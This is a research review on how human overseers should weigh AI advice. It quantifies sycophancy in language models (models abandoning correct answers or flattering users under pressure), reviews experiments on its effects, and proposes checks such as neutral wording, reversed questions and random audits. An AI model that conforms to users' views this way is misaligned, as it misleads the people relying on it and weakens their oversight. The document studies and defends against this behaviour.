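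Even someone who reasons perfectly can appear to show either bias, depending on how strong their initial view is. If an unsafe release does no more harm than a safe one does good, an overseer who is 70% sure that a change is safe should follow the AI's warning, but one who is 95% sure should release the change anyway. Both are following Bayes' rule, but an observer who saw only cases in which the AI was wrong might accuse the first overseer of automation bias, and one who saw only cases in which it was right might accuse the second of confirmation bias.

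Expertise usually makes people harder to mislead, partly because it gives them stronger and more accurate views. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging reports with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right, but 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. Advanced residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among early-stage residents.

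Experience doesn't always protect people. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the most experienced radiologists still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In Rosenbacke's melanoma reanalysis, the most experienced clinicians were especially likely to change right answers to wrong ones. This may be because people who are right more often have more right answers to change. The mammography and resident studies also used different tasks, since the residents read descriptions of findings instead of interpreting the images.

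When a question is hard, people are less sure of their own answer and so have more reason to defer to AI advice. They are also less able to detect a mistake when the advice is hard to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as checking becomes harder. A question that is hard to answer isn't always hard to check. A cancer may be hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points to it, whereas checking a complex diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one.

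### Is it a bias to accept agreement more readily?

Advice that agrees with a competent person is more likely to be right than advice that disagrees. The overseer in the example agrees with the AI on 66% of changes. The AI is right in 95% of those cases (63 ÷ 66), but in only 79% of the cases where they disagree (27 ÷ 34). An overseer who accepts advice more readily when it agrees with them may be responding to this difference, so the preference alone isn't evidence of bias.

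The same applies to estimates. The AI that Rosbach and colleagues used was highly accurate on about half of the images and much less reliable on the rest. Suppose a pathologist's estimates have a typical error of 10 points, and the AI's have a typical error of 5 points on half of all images and 30 on the others. The pathologist can't tell which kind of image they are looking at, but the AI's figure provides a clue:

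| Distance between the two estimates | Probability that this is an image the AI handles well | Best weight for the AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 72% | 0.60 |
| 25 points | 24% | 0.27 |

An ideal pathologist would therefore give much less weight to the AI when it disagreed strongly. The error sizes are invented, but they show that a drop in weight like the one Rosbach and colleagues found, from 0.60 to 0.43, could be reasonable. Looking only at cases where participants were wrong doesn't solve the problem, because they didn't know which cases those were.

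A better test would compare people's responses with the correct ones. Researchers could ask participants how confident they are, tell them how accurate an independent AI is, show them its answer and ask again. The change in confidence shows how much weight a person gave the answer. The table lists some possible results for an overseer who starts at 70% and knows the AI is 90% accurate. A weight of 9 means the overseer multiplied or divided their odds by nine.

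| Response | Confidence after "safe" | Confidence after "unsafe" | Weight given to agreement | Weight given to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 21% | 9 | 9 |
| Too much trust in the AI | 99% | 5% | 42 | 44 |
| Too little trust in the AI | 88% | 44% | 3 | 3 |
| Confirmation bias | 95% | 50% | 9 | 2.3 |

Only an overseer with confirmation bias gives the two answers different weights. Because the correct weights are known, this test would separate bias from a sensible response to the AI's accuracy.

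Researchers could also choose questions that people get right only half the time, and tell participants this. An independent AI with 90% accuracy would then be right 90% of the time whether it agreed or disagreed with them, so they would have no good reason to trust it more when it agreed. Or researchers could study beliefs that have no bearing on the right answer. If a stereotype is irrelevant to a case, advice that fits it is no more likely to be correct, so following that advice more often is a bias.

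Finding out whether the AI caused an error requires a comparison group without AI, because a physician who accepted a false confirmation might have made the same mistake anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized simulation with an unassisted condition. The researchers expected AI assistance to improve physicians' accuracy overall, but also to make them more likely to submit a wrong diagnosis if the AI showed it to them. Detecting omission errors also requires a record of what people examined, as in the eye-tracking study, because a person can give the AI's answer the right weight and still stop looking too soon.

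All these tests assume an AI that doesn't adapt its answers to the participant's view. If it conforms to that view half the time, its agreement should get a weight of 1.73, while its disagreement should still get 9. Confirmation bias is then more harmful, because it favours the answers that should get less weight. The overseer with confirmation bias in the table would end up 95% sure after hearing "safe" when they should be 80% sure, and 50% sure after hearing "unsafe" when they should be 21% sure.

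## How far AI systems lean toward users' views, and whether users allow for it

Agreement from an independent AI with 90% accuracy has a likelihood ratio of 9, but if the same AI conforms to the user's view half the time, the ratio falls to 1.73. Researchers try to measure how far a particular model conforms by varying what the user says and checking whether the answer changes. Others have studied whether people already allow for sycophancy in AI advice. If they do, telling them to discount the advice further could make them too suspicious of it.

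### The basic test

The usual test asks a model the same question on behalf of users with different opinions. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes a version with questions from surveys on philosophy, language research and politics. An invented user states an opinion, and the model must pick one of the listed answers. An answer that matches the user's opinion counts as sycophantic. The score is the share of answers that don't match, so a higher score means less sycophancy.

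If users are evenly split between two possible answers, a model that ignored their views would match half the users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran the test on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. It matched the user 71.7% of the time on language research and up to 79.9% on the other subjects. A model that adopted the user's view a fraction c of the time (its conformity rate) and otherwise ignored it would match c + (1 − c) × 0.5 of such users, so these scores correspond to conformity rates of about 0.43 and 0.60.

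Those are questions of opinion, and a model may have no firm answer to abandon. An overseer with a factual question needs to know how often the AI abandons a correct answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure "regressive" and the reverse "progressive".

Regressive changes, from a right judgment to a wrong one, matter far more to an overseer than changes from wrong to right, because an AI with 90% accuracy has nine times as many right judgments to abandon as wrong ones. Suppose the AI gives up 20% of its judgments, right or wrong, when the overseer holds the opposite view. It then agrees with the overseer 92% of the time when the overseer is right and 28% of the time when the overseer is wrong, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3.3. If it gave up 80% of its wrong judgments and still 20% of its right ones, the ratio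 would rise only to 3.5. If it gave up 10% of its right judgments and still 20% of its wrong ones, the ratio would rise to 4.8.

The measured rate also depends on how many wrong opinions the test tries on each question. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) includes only questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options swap places, which removes many lucky guesses. It counts a question as flipped if at least one of the wrong opinions changes the answer, so an overseer who voices only one would see fewer flips.

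Repeated pressure has a larger effect. Naveed and Fain had a simulated user keep arguing for wrong answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark, and GPT-5.4-mini finished with the right answer 59.6% of the time. It did so 81.9% of the time with instructions to put accuracy first, and 8.7% with instructions to put agreement first. All three versions scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test without a user arguing, so the instructions changed how the model responded to pressure rather than how much it knew.

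It is less serious for an AI to change its tone to suit a user than to change its answer. *FIGS* (2026) points out that the founding studies of sycophancy did not separate acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. An AI that answers "I can see why you trust this change, but it is unsafe" is polite without weakening its warning.

### Separating flattery from learning

The basic test has a deeper flaw, because an AI can have good reason to move toward the user's view. Suppose an AI reads some code and estimates a 40% chance that a change is safe. It then learns that an overseer, who has separate evidence and is right 70% of the time, thinks the change is safe. Multiplying the AI's initial odds of 2 to 3 by the overseer's 7 to 3 gives 14 to 9, or 61%. The AI should switch its answer from "unsafe" to "safe", but the basic test would count this as sycophancy.

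Atwell and colleagues designed BASIL to distinguish treating a user's opinion as evidence from favoring it because it is the user's. They asked models for probabilities on questions with uncertain answers, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. Each question came in three versions: with no opinion attached, with a third party predicting the outcome, and with the user making the same prediction. A model that treats opinions purely as evidence should respond about equally to the user and the third party, since it has no special information about either.

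The table converts their results into the average factor by which each opinion multiplied a model's odds.

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Further effect if the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 1.09 | × 1.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | × 1.38 | × 1.08 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | × 1.20 | × 1.22 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | × 1.30 | × 1.42 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | × 0.92 | × 1.87 |
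| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | × 0.96 | × 3.20 |

GPT-4o mini looks fairly sycophantic on the basic test, but about four fifths of its movement came from being given any opinion, whether the user's or someone else's. The small Llama models moved toward the user's opinion but not the third party's. A factor of 1.07 would move a 70% estimate to 71%, while a factor of 3.2 would move it to 88%. Atwell and colleagues note that quoting only one outsider may suggest what the user thinks, so the last column may understate sycophancy.

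BASIL also compares a model's answer with the one its own beliefs imply. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 50% chance, and judges new evidence twice as likely if the outcome will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, its new estimate should be 67%. An estimate of 75% would be over-updating, and 60% would be under-updating.

The user's opinion pushed a model further from its own Bayesian answer when the model had already over-updated, but usually brought it closer when it had under-updated, which Atwell and colleagues describe as being right for the wrong reason. The increase in error among over-updating models is partly arithmetic, because they looked at cases in which an estimate that was already too high rose further. Across all cases, the effect on error varied by model.

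This Bayesian answer accounts for the new evidence but not the user's opinion, so a model that gave the opinion fair weight would also appear wrong. The comparison with a third party is therefore the better test of flattery. The Bayesian comparison shows whether an opinion moved the model away from its own assessment of the evidence.

Training can make a model favour the user's opinion less without making it more independent. Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers. The extra effect of the user's opinion fell from a factor of 3.20 to 1.13, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from 0.96 to 1.93. If an overseer tells such a model what a colleague thinks, the model may repeat the colleague's view.

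### How sycophantic current models are

Sycophancy varies widely by subject. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when people pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

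The grader looked for signs of sycophancy, such as undeserved praise or giving way when challenged. These percentages are not conformity rates, because the grader did not check what Claude would have told someone with the opposite view. An AI can also agree with a user 100% of the time without sounding sycophantic.

Tests of AI tutors found smaller differences between school subjects. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports sycophancy rates of 17.5% in chemistry, 16.9% in economics and 10.4% in biology. A few families of misconceptions accounted for most cases in each subject. The automated judges disagreed on 15.2% of the economics answers and 8.6% of the biology answers, so some of the difference may come from the grading.

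*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) comes closer to measuring conformity, because it compares the verdict a model gives independently with what it tells the user. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged personal disputes and unpopular opinions. In the disputes, the models mostly shifted from blaming the user to clearing them. With the unpopular opinions, they seldom moved from disagreement to full agreement, but often moved to partial agreement. An AI that tells a user something is "mostly safe" may therefore have judged it unsafe independently.

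In the test closest to an overseer's situation, Naveed and Fain had GPT-5.4-mini review arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without the user saying "I really like" it. When an AI judge saw a difference between the two versions of the feedback, the one given after the compliment was more positive 94.7% of the time. That figure measures how consistently praise increased, but not by how much.

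Newer models have improved on some measures. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about discouraging "wet blanket" responses. Yet Sonnet 5 adopted users' conflicting suggestions 78% of the time in the tests by Shapira and colleagues. An overseer can't infer a conformity rate from a developer's statement that a model has improved.

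### An experiment in which sycophantic advice narrowed disagreement

If sycophantic advice pushes people toward what they already think, two people who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after consulting the same AI. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in March 2026 with about 1,500 American adults and 30 tasks, including estimating a tax bill, investing money and deciding how much to give a stranger. Each participant did ten tasks, first saying which way they leaned and then deciding either without AI or after talking for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The suggested opening message told the AI which way the participant leaned.

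The AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised did. But the conversations brought the decisions of participants with opposite leanings closer together, from about 1.03 standard deviations apart in tasks without AI to 0.22 less than that, which closed about a fifth of the gap. The estimated gap was smaller with AI in 25 of the 30 tasks.

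Convergence is no benefit if people converge on a wrong answer, but in the tasks with a correct answer, the AI also reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. People became more confident in their decisions, but the AI did not make the two groups' confidence in their own sides diverge.

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic AI would drive the two groups apart. Only 10% expected convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The experts were given a definition of sycophancy and asked about it before they made their forecasts, which may have encouraged them to expect harm.

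In three or four of their ten tasks, participants instead talked to a version instructed to help them feel confident in the view they leaned toward. This version was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument. The added sycophancy did harm compared with the ordinary AI because it removed nearly all the convergence, but it left the two groups only about as far apart as they were without AI.

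Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary AI, and none was as sycophantic as the enhanced version. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. This comparison covered only first replies, so it can't show which models yield to users later in a conversation.

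### Did participants correct for the slant?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect AI to be sycophantic and adjust for its usual slant. Their formal model shows that this adjustment would still let people get the useful information. But people who don't adjust can also converge if the AI's information outweighs its slant.

The two overseers in the server-cost example start 6 points apart and expect no slant. If the AI shades its estimate by 3 points toward each of them, they stay 6 points apart on average, but if it shades by only 1 point, they end up 2.8 points apart. These results resemble the experiment's, with convergence under mild sycophancy and none under strong sycophancy, even though neither overseer allows for any slant.

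People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, which is the better evidence that users correct for AI's slant. Frequent users may have learned from experience what slant to expect. But they also found the conversations more useful, so they may instead have asked better questions or trusted the answers more.

Even if people correct for the usual slant, they don't seem to adjust for how slanted a particular AI is. Participants weren't told which version they had, and the more sycophantic one influenced them as though its extra supporting arguments were real evidence. A correction learned from one AI can therefore be too small for a more sycophantic one.

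### Experiments in which agreeable AI did harm

Batista and Griffiths found that an ordinary chatbot can keep people from discovering they are wrong. They asked 557 participants to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6; the rule was that all three had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence. GPT-5.1 supplied the later sequences under different instructions.

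| How the AI chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a preset list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No special instructions about sequences, but told to validate the participant | 11.8% | Not listed |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

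A person who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 seems to have strong support for the guess. If the AI were picking three even numbers from 2 to 20 at random, only 8 of the 1,000 possible sequences would fit the guess. A person who believed the AI was picking this way should multiply the odds of the guess, compared with the true rule, by 125. But if the AI chose the sequence because it fitted the guess, the sequence would be just as likely under the true rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

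Random sequences worked better than sequences chosen to contradict the guess. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "up by two" but still fits "increasing even numbers", while a random sequence such as 14-4-8 rules out both. An AI that always opposes its user is therefore less useful than one that gives a fair sample.

More people dropped out of the random group, where about 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses. Even if everyone who dropped out had failed to find the rule, about 25% of the random group would still have found it. A more important limit is that every participant used an AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary GPT-5.1 was worse than no help.

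Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Those whose AI endorsed them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

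In another of these experiments, participants read identical advice that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less, but the advice changed their judgments just as much. People can therefore say they distrust an adviser without discounting its advice. Participants also often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair".

Cheng and colleagues did not include a group without AI or a group with a neutral AI, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiment therefore shows only that the endorsing and disapproving AIs had different effects on people's belief that they were right. The endorsing AI may have strengthened that belief, or the disapproving AI may have weakened it.

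An experiment on politics did include such a comparison. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied 3,285 people discussing subjects such as gun control and immigration. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, a control group talked to the AI about owning cats and dogs. An AI instructed to validate people's views made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while one instructed to challenge their views had the opposite effect.

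One-sided facts caused most of this change, and validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants saw the sycophantic AI as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. But Conlon and Schwardmann, summarising the same experiments, report that standard models without special instructions had no effect on attitudes.

Naveed and Fain's November 2026 experiment found that people liked an AI less when it was less agreeable than usual. The 200 participants discussed three policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini. They rated the version that put accuracy first 0.78 points less respectful than the ordinary version on a five-point scale, 0.64 points less satisfying and 0.52 points less trustworthy. Yet participants changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions.

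The accuracy-first AI seemed more likely to create doubt. Confidence fell in 13.9% of its discussions, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary AI, but the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline after correction for multiple tests. The instructions also changed the AI's warmth, so people may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with the AI's help, and its instructions made no detectable difference to the quality of the emails.

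Two versions with extra sycophancy got no higher ratings than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic AI slightly less useful. People may prefer the amount of agreement they are used to, which would explain why they give a less agreeable AI lower ratings but don't want a more agreeable one.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing sycophantic AI with different things.

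| Experiment | AI tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No AI | Opposite-leaning people moved closer together, with fewer errors |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra sycophantic | No AI | No clear change in the gap |
| Rathje and colleagues | Extra sycophantic | Chat about pets | More extreme and certain attitudes |
| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary | Random examples | Fewer discoveries, more confidence |
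| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing | Disapproving AI | More conviction, less willingness to make amends |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Accuracy-first AI | Similar rate of opinion change, fewer drops in confidence |

An AI that leans toward users' views can leave them better off than no advice would, but worse off than better advice would. In Case 1, where an unsafe release does as much harm as a safe one does good, an honest AI with 90% accuracy is worth 0.20, and one that conforms half the time is worth 0.10. Researchers would therefore measure a gain of 0.10 if they compared the conforming AI with no AI, and a loss of 0.10 if they compared it with the honest AI.

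The experiments also measured different outcomes. Higher confidence helps people if their accuracy also rises, as it did in Conlon and Schwardmann's objective tasks, but it is dangerous if they remain wrong, as most did in the number game. Political questions and personal quarrels have no agreed right answer, so becoming more certain about them doesn't by itself show that someone is wrong.

The AI's knowledge probably matters most. An AI that can work out a tax bill gives people information they lacked, even if it also flatters them. In the number game, the sequences were the main source of new information, and the ordinary AI chose them much as an AI instructed to confirm people's guesses did. In a quarrel, the AI has only the user's account, so it has almost no independent evidence about what happened. Its agreement that the other person was at fault should count for very little.

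Two findings still conflict. Extra sycophancy made political attitudes more extreme than a chat about pets did, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's study it did not drive economic decisions further apart than they were without AI. People may resist correction more on political questions, or the political chatbots may have left out more of the opposing case. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic AI still devoted 23% of its arguments to the other side. The subject alone may not explain the difference, since they found no significant variation between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

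### What this implies for trained overseers

Most of these participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes with an AI and had little at stake. A trained overseer knows more about the subject, so some of the AI's arguments will be easier to check, but fewer of them will be new. If people moved closer together because they learned new information, the overseer may gain less from a sycophantic AI than these participants did, while hearing just as much flattery.

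Training overseers doesn't guarantee that they will allow for AI systems' lean toward users' views. The physicians in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in AI still made more mistakes when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors, although that trial did not test sycophancy. Overseers who have learned how far to trust one model may also misjudge its replacement, or the same model after someone changes its instructions.

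An experiment on overseers would need a group without AI, a group with an AI that isn't told their views, and a group with an AI that is. Comparing the first two groups would show whether advice helps at all, and comparing the last two would show how much sycophancy reduces that benefit. Measuring overseers' confidence before and after each AI answer would show whether they already discount agreement.

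Until someone runs the test, telling all overseers to trust AI agreement less could help some and harm others. In Case 2, an overseer who correctly allows for a 40% conformity rate is 83% sure the change is safe after the AI says "safe". Release requires 80%, so they release it. If a training course persuades them to discount the same answer again, their confidence could fall below 80%, and they would hold back a change they should have released.

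## Ways of asking and checking that make agreement informative

An overseer who doesn't know how far an AI leans toward their view can test it, or ask in a way that reveals less of that view. Hiding an opinion lowers the conformity rate, and asking for new evidence reduces overlap with the evidence the overseer already has. Other practices measure how reliable the AI is or counter the overseer's own biases. All these practices take time, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

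### Asking without revealing your view

An AI can't conform to an opinion it doesn't know. If an AI is 90% accurate on its own but conforms half the time when it knows the overseer's view, hiding that view raises the likelihood ratio of its agreement from 1.73 to 9. The overseer can hide it by asking "Is this change safe or unsafe?" instead of "I think this change is safe. Do you agree?"

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) compared AI replies to questions with replies to statements that made the same claims. They wrote 40 questions on debatable subjects, from hobbies to medicine, and ten matching statements for each. AI graders scored replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and the scores rose as the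 user sounded more certain.

Someone who has already written a statement can have an AI rewrite it as a question before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic did. It worked best when one model rewrote the statement and a second model saw only the question.

These scores aren't conformity rates, because the graders judged the manner of the replies and the topics had no clear right answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that researchers have studied sycophancy less on questions with verifiable answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test three small open models. When a user disputed a model's answer, naming an alternative ("I think the answer is B") made the model 14 to 49 percentage points more likely to give the alternative.

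An overseer can reveal a view without stating it. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes early research in which even weakly expressed beliefs moved models toward agreement. A question such as "This is safe to release, right?" shows which answer the overseer expects, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that endings like "right?" press a listener to confirm. A draft release announcement or a file containing only the tests that passed can also show what the overseer hopes to hear.

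Neutral wording also fails if the assistant remembers from an earlier conversation that the overseer argued for the change. The overseer therefore needs a new session with memory switched off, or a colleague who can submit the question without knowing the overseer's view.

If the overseer withholds their opinion, the AI may lack something they know. The overseer can avoid much of this problem by giving the AI all the relevant facts, favourable and unfavourable, without the conclusion they drew from them. They can then combine the AI's answer with their own opinion.

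Making an AI less agreeable can also make it agree less when the user is right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, altered the internal activity of a small Llama model to make it agree less. Its agreement with opinions fell sharply, but its agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 20%. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained to resist users may also fail to learn from them when it should.

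### Asking again with the opposite view

Suppose the overseer has already told the AI that they think the change is safe, and it answered "safe". They can open a fresh session, tell it that they think the change is unsafe, and ask again. If the AI's own judgment is the same in both sessions, there are two possible results:

- It answers "safe" again. It has now contradicted the view it heard, so "safe" must be its own judgment. The agreement deserves the full ratio of 9, and the overseer can be 95% sure.
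- It answers "unsafe". It has followed the overseer both times, which is equally likely whichever answer it privately favours. The two answers together carry no information, and the overseer should stay at 70%.

The second question is most useful when the overseer needs agreement in order to act. In Case 2, where release requires 80% confidence, asking once is worth only 0.005 if the AI conforms half the time, while asking both ways is worth about 0.26, half the value of an honest adviser. In Case 1 the second question adds nothing, because only warnings matter there and they already need no discounting.

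Buchan used reversed questions to separate conformity from stable opinions. The Llama model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and usually disagreed with users who preferred films, which suggests a stable opinion rather than flattery. On cats and dogs, it agreed with whichever side the user took. Neutral wording cut agreement on topics like this from 93% to 5%, but disagreement is just as uninformative if the model rejects both sides.

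Reversed questions on many changes give an estimate of the conformity rate:

c = share of "safe" answers when the user favours "safe" − share of "safe" answers when the user favours "unsafe"

If the AI answers "safe" to 83 of 100 changes when the overseer favours "safe", and to 33 of the same changes when the overseer favours "unsafe", subtracting the second share from the first gives a conformity rate of about 0.5. The AI's sincere "safe" answers appear equally often in both shares, so they cancel and leave only the conforming ones. With 100 changes, chance would typically move this estimate by about 5 percentage points.

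Randomness makes a simple count of changed answers misleading. An AI that never conforms, but gives its usual answer only 90% of the time, will answer differently across two sessions on 18% of questions. Half of those differences go against the views the user stated, so the formula correctly averages zero. Huang and Zhang solved the same problem by replaying each conversation without the user's opinion and subtracting the changes that still occurred. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pressure.

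A single run can also miss conformity. Gupta and colleagues point out that if a model conforms in 20% of runs, its most likely answer is still a non-conforming one, so they ran each question 20 times. Huang and Zhang calculate that even 21 identical answers are compatible with a model that would answer differently up to 13% of the time.

Asking "Are you sure?" is not a substitute for stating the opposite view. Huang and Zhang found almost no relation between how much models changed their answers when a user stated an opinion and how much they did when a user only disputed the answer. GPT-5-mini changed its verdicts on moral stories 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion than after no comment, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points after the opinion and 22 after the challenge.

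When an AI changes its answer after a challenge, the new answer may be better. On arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when a user objected, and it abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually conceded without showing any new work, and when the user stated an opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. An overseer should look for new reasoning before giving weight to a changed answer.

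The second question belongs in a fresh session because a model's earlier answer influences its next one. Huang and Zhang took answers that a model rarely gave and inserted them into the conversation as the model's own. The model then abandoned them about half as often as it would have when answering afresh, and even less often if the inserted answer came with reasons.

The formula also counts an AI as conforming when it reasonably treats the overseer's opinion as evidence. This is what an overseer needs, because agreement that depends on their own opinion gives them less new evidence for it, whatever the AI's motive.

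### Judging before or after seeing the advice

An overseer can write down their own judgment before looking at the AI's, which may protect them from automation bias. This doesn't change the AI's answer, as long as the AI can't see what they wrote. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that hides the AI's output until an accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level.

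Whether the overseer judges a change before or after seeing the AI's answer affects what their agreement means to other people. Suppose a manager who starts at 50% learns that the overseer and the AI both consider a change safe. If they judged it separately, the manager can multiply the AI's likelihood ratio of 9 by the overseer's 7/3 to get odds of 21 to 1, or 95%. If the overseer saw the AI's answer first and simply adopts such answers half the time (a conformity rate of 50%), the overseer's "safe" has a ratio of only 1.3 (0.85 ÷ 0.65) instead of 2.3, and the manager should then be 92% sure.

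In 2021 Zana Buçinca and co-authors tested designs that force people to think before accepting AI advice. Depending on the design, participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or request it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation, but participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

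Newer trials have not shown that judging a case before seeing the AI's advice produces better decisions overall. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial on diagnosis, clinicians scored 85% when they used AI as a first opinion, 82% when they used it as a second opinion and 75% with conventional resources only. The 3-point difference between first and second opinion could easily be chance, but clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. In *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, Introzzi (2025) found similar improvements and similar reliance on the AI whether people saw its advice immediately or only after giving a first answer.

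The AI in the diagnosis trial scored 87% by itself, so clinicians had good reason to rely on it. Judging first should help more when the AI is weaker than the person, or when its errors are ones the person would have caught. Neither trial measured whether people gave the AI's agreement the right weight.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that information has more influence when people see it early. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a number either before or after background information and then made an estimate. On average, their estimates moved 51% of the way from that number to the truth if they saw the number first, and 68% if they saw it last.

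Recording a view doesn't make a person immune to advice, nor should it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had made their own estimates still moved about halfway toward the AI's. Writing down a wrong judgment may also make it harder to give up. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* leaves open whether the procedure reduces harmful reliance or entrenches the accountant's mistakes.

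A clearer benefit is that the record shows what the AI changed. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 medical practitioners. Final decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely. A match can mean that the AI persuaded someone or that they already held the same view. To tell these apart, overseers can record their answer and confidence before and after the advice, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes as standard research procedure.

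### Checking a random share of agreements

Overseers who check only surprising answers reward an AI for agreeing, and they never discover false confirmations. They can address both problems by also checking a random sample of agreements. The sample has to be random because overseers who picked the cases themselves would tend to pick those they already doubted.

Suppose each check reveals whether an answer was right, and the overseer wants to know whether an adviser is 90% or 70% accurate. The table shows how often an adviser at each accuracy level would pass a test on a random sample of its answers.

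| Answers checked | Right answers needed to pass | 90% adviser passes | 70% adviser passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 24% |
| 40 | 33 | 96% | 6% |

Ten checks are too few, because more than a third of the weaker advisers would pass. Forty are enough to make a mistake in either direction unlikely.

An overseer who checks only disagreements can't tell how reliable an AI's agreement is. If the overseer is right 70% of the time and the AI's own judgment is right 90% of the time, the AI is right in 79% of their disagreements. This is true whether it always answers honestly or conforms to the overseer's view half the time. But when the two agree, the honest AI is right 95% of the time and the conforming one only 80%. Checking about 45 randomly chosen agreements would usually distinguish them. If the overseer passes an AI with up to four errors, the honest AI fails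 about 5% of the time and the conforming one passes about 4% of the time.

An overseer who checks a tenth of the honest AI's agreements would need about 680 changes to reach 45 checks, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. It therefore makes sense to check a larger share at first and after each update.

A useful record lists the overseer's first view, whether the AI knew it, the AI's answer, the decision and the outcome. The overseer can then use a random sample of checked changes to estimate the likelihood ratio of agreement without knowing the AI's accuracy or conformity rate. If the overseer favoured "safe" each time, and the AI approved 66 of 70 safe changes and 16 of 30 unsafe ones, the ratio is about 1.8.

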